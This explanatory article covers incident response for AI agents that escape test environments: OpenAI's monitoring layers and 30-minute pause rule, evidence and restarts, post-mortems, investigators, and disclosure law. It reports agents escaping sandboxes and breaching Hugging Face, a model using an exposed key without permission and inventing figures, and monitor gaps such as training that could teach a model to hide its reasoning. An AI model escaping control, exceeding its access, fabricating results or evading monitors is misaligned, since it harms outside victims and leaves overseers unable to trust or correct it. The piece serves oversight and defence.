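Most other alerts need interpretation, and OpenAI leaves much of this to AI. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use in the cases they flag, plus a random 5 percent of the rest. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads more of the record and can run code to examine the evidence. Training runs of the most capable models skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewing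 model.

These steps are not fully independent. According to OpenAI, the reviewing model has the same context that the agent had when it acted, so a false statement in the prompt could mislead both. Anthropic had this kind of problem when a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged very little of its behaviour. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network records, which would show a real connection regardless of what was in the prompt.

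Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies want people to verify the key facts of an incident, and want models from a different family than the one under investigation to cross-check them. That would reduce the risk that METR and Redwood took when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack it had taken part in.

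### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. Each alert goes to safety, security and research staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use by its Astra model after concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

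Under this rule, staff do not need to understand an alert before they stop a run. Knight Capital's staff had no such rule and spent 45 minutes looking for the cause while their router kept trading.

Thirty minutes is only part of the delay before staff pause an agent. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised, and it is moving towards checking its most sensitive runs at least every 30 minutes. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could act for about an hour and a half before staff paused it. That would have been fast enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents had been online for days before the break-in. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which a single request deleted within nine seconds. Only a limit on the agent's permissions or a delay on the deletion itself would have worked in time.

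By November, OpenAI had added an automatic pause, as well as an alert, for any frontier research model that reached the internet, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI says Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The 30-minute rule therefore matters most for alerts that are harder to interpret than internet access.

**False alarms.** Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day and an agent escapes in one of them. The monitor catches 95 percent of escapes and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs. It raises about 100 false alarms a day, and just under 1 percent of its alerts are real. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to clear, clearing them takes 25 staff hours a day. Staff have to pause any harmless run whose alarm they cannot clear in time.

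Pausing ten runs out of 10,000 disrupts little testing. But if thousands of agents share one environment and staff can only stop them all together, ten pauses a day could make testing nearly impossible. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive when staff can stop a small part of the system. Japan AISI, a Japanese government body, warns that operators who cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. Giving each run its own environment would make a cautious rule less disruptive.

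The rule also creates pressure to dismiss alerts as false, because that is the only way to keep a run going. Even without a deadline, Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training tasks. An operator could guard against this by recording the reason for each dismissal and having someone outside the project review a sample. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

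OpenAI replayed the July attack with its new monitors on. The monitors alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of this test. The figures also do not obviously match OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents were online from 8 July, more than three days before they obtained anything from Hugging Face. The replay therefore seems to count from a later escape. If so, it does not show whether the monitors would have caught the first one.

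A real escape on 20 September is better evidence, because no one could have prepared the monitors for it. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused more widely. It now gives the dates of that wider pause as 20 September to 1 October.

Both cases show how quickly OpenAI can detect an escape, but they are weak evidence for the rule, which concerns what staff do when they cannot tell whether an alert is real. Testing the rule would require a record of the alerts since August that shows how long staff took over each one, what they decided and whether they were right.

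### Evidence and restarts

After a stop, staff first need to save the evidence. The agencies ask operators to keep the model's weights, its environment, the network logs and the actions that controls rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. If a machine is used for only one run and then deleted, its records are lost unless the operator has stored copies elsewhere. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried about the sensitive information such records may contain.

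The agencies then recommend revoking any credentials the agent used, rebuilding the environment from copies that staff have verified, and repairing or reporting the flaws it exploited. Before restarting, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permissions and stop controls work. Somebody should write down who approved the restart and what risk remains.

Operators should also check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. A replay only tests routes that an agent has already used. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 6 July, and less than two days later agents got online again by another route. After a replay, an operator could let new agents try to escape the controls inside a second barrier, and then begin with a small number of runs, as in a staged release.

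OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The agencies accept this kind of test only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm critical systems. People or ordinary software therefore need to check the outer barrier separately before the test begins.

When an incident happens during training, the agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that the operator should not restart in a way that reinforces the unwanted behaviour or makes it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned an unauthorised message board, the model might learn to stop mentioning the board while still using it. Monitoring its reasoning would then reveal less.

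### Blameless post-mortems

In a blameless post-mortem, reviewers look for the systemic causes of a failure and do not assign personal fault. Software companies borrowed the idea from aviation and medicine. Reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, because engineers who fear punishment tend to leave out the details that others most need. In a blameless review of Knight's failure, they would ask why the company installed software without a second check, not who missed the eighth server.

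The method suits slips and lapses, because someone else could easily make the same mistake. It is less suitable when somebody knowingly takes a serious risk, so some organisations exclude reckless conduct from it. It can also be too lenient towards managers. Irregular mentioned time pressure, but a useful review would have to establish who set the schedule and why nobody moved the deadline.

A company's post-mortem usually covers only the part of the system it controls. Anthropic could not explain Irregular's network settings, and Irregular had not written Anthropic's prompt. The company also decides, with legal advice, what to publish. The National Law Review article by a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green suggests that companies conduct investigations under counsel's direction, where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible advice for a company that expects to be sued, but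 it gives the company a reason to keep its frankest account private.

Trying not to blame people can also lead to blaming the model. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that the word "rogue" distracts from poor engineering. He wants strict liability for financial losses caused by unconstrained agents, and expects insurers to demand better controls. Tenable would gain from more spending on security. Liability might still work where a post-mortem does not, because a company would have to pay for losses that now fall on outsiders. However, the company might also write less down.

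### Independent investigators

Under the international rules in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while a separate agency regulates the airlines. Manufacturers and airlines help the NTSB gather facts because they know the aircraft, but the board does its own analysis. Courts cannot admit the board's report on the probable cause as evidence in a claim for damages. The board can only recommend changes, so its influence depends largely on its reputation and on publishing what it finds.

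The US government tried a similar model for computer security in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board with members from government and industry. The board had no power to compel testimony, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign. An investigator for AI incidents would need more secure independence and the right to demand records.

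The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to log their incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

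The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests retraining models without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This work could take weeks or months, so METR proposes narrower early reports that give the public the basic facts. Its July study at OpenAI, with six days on site and a period that the company chose, was closer to an early report than to a full investigation.

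METR's proposal centres on the models' motives and how training produced them. An accident investigator would spend as much time on the people involved, and would ask why OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June and why the company resumed its tests so soon after rebuilding the service. METR could ask such questions in the staff interviews it has requested.

Critics cited by Johnson think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to reconstruct a break-in, but they may know less about how training shapes a model. A good investigation of the Hugging Face attack would have needed both kinds of expertise. Access remains a problem with either choice, because investigators who work by invitation have to keep the company willing to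 invite them again.

### Telling affected parties, governments and the public

Under the agencies' reporting practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only used those systems to reach another target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders, and set up a channel for receiving warnings from outside. DSEWiki's administrator might have been able to complain through such a channel once it was clear whose agents were posting.

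*What Also Happened*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's criteria for choosing whom to tell first about incidents. OpenAI prioritises cases in which models may have bypassed an outsider's security or impaired an online service, and cases that otherwise harmed a website or service. Thezvi accuses OpenAI of "slow walking" its disclosures, partly because it has so many incidents to sort through, and notes that it lets affected organisations decide whether to make their incidents public. This respects the organisations' wishes, but outsiders therefore cannot count the incidents from public announcements.

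OpenAI's September disclosure framework commits it to publishing cases of misaligned behaviour even before it has fully fixed them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the first six. In one, a model used an exposed key without permission while looking up earnings in a California county, then invented the figures it could not find. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, almost four months before publishing the case. Employees can now propose an incident for disclosure, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

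Under the ten practices, operators should meet their existing legal obligations, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then share more information voluntarily. The practices create no new legal duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must warn an authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the act defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false tip in Philadelphia and the Medicare breach would probably not qualify.

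Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to people, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It is less clear how the duty applies to unreleased research models.

European data protection law also gives organisations 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data after becoming aware of them. If an agent copies a company's customer records, the company may not know until the developer tells it. If the developer takes ten weeks to do so, the company can still meet its deadline, but its customers will have gone ten weeks without a warning.

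The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it was still pending in October. In November, California's attorney general announced that the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and was seeking a court order requiring safeguards.

Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga executive who criticised the exclusion of prompt injection, argues in TechRadar that the agencies' guidance as a whole neglects victims outside the test. Mitiga sells detection and response services to organisations that could become victims, so it would benefit if more of them felt at risk. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that train and test agents, but they did include notification and the sharing of transcripts.

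His objection still has some force. An organisation that receives a warning has to work out which records to request, which credentials to replace and whom to tell, but the practices are not written for its staff. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, has companies check whether their response plans cover a break-in by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what customers are owed. Services Australia received its warning at a general e-mail address twelve weeks after the event, and voluntary practices give victims no right to earlier notice.

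The agencies invite operators to report incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Eurasia Review proposes a common format so that organisations and countries could compare reports. Each report would include the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what effects followed.

Aviation has collected voluntary reports of errors and near misses since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers send the reports to NASA, which is not their regulator and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI company has less reason to volunteer a report if a state that is suing its competitor might obtain it. A reporting scheme for AI would probably need to offer similar protection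 for near misses, but not for a company that hid a real break-in.

Reports alone would not show how often containment fails, because an operator that looks carefully for open connections will report more of them than one that doesn't. Each report would also need to state how many runs the operator checked and how. Finding 10 open connections in 1,000 runs suggests a much bigger problem than finding 10 in a million.
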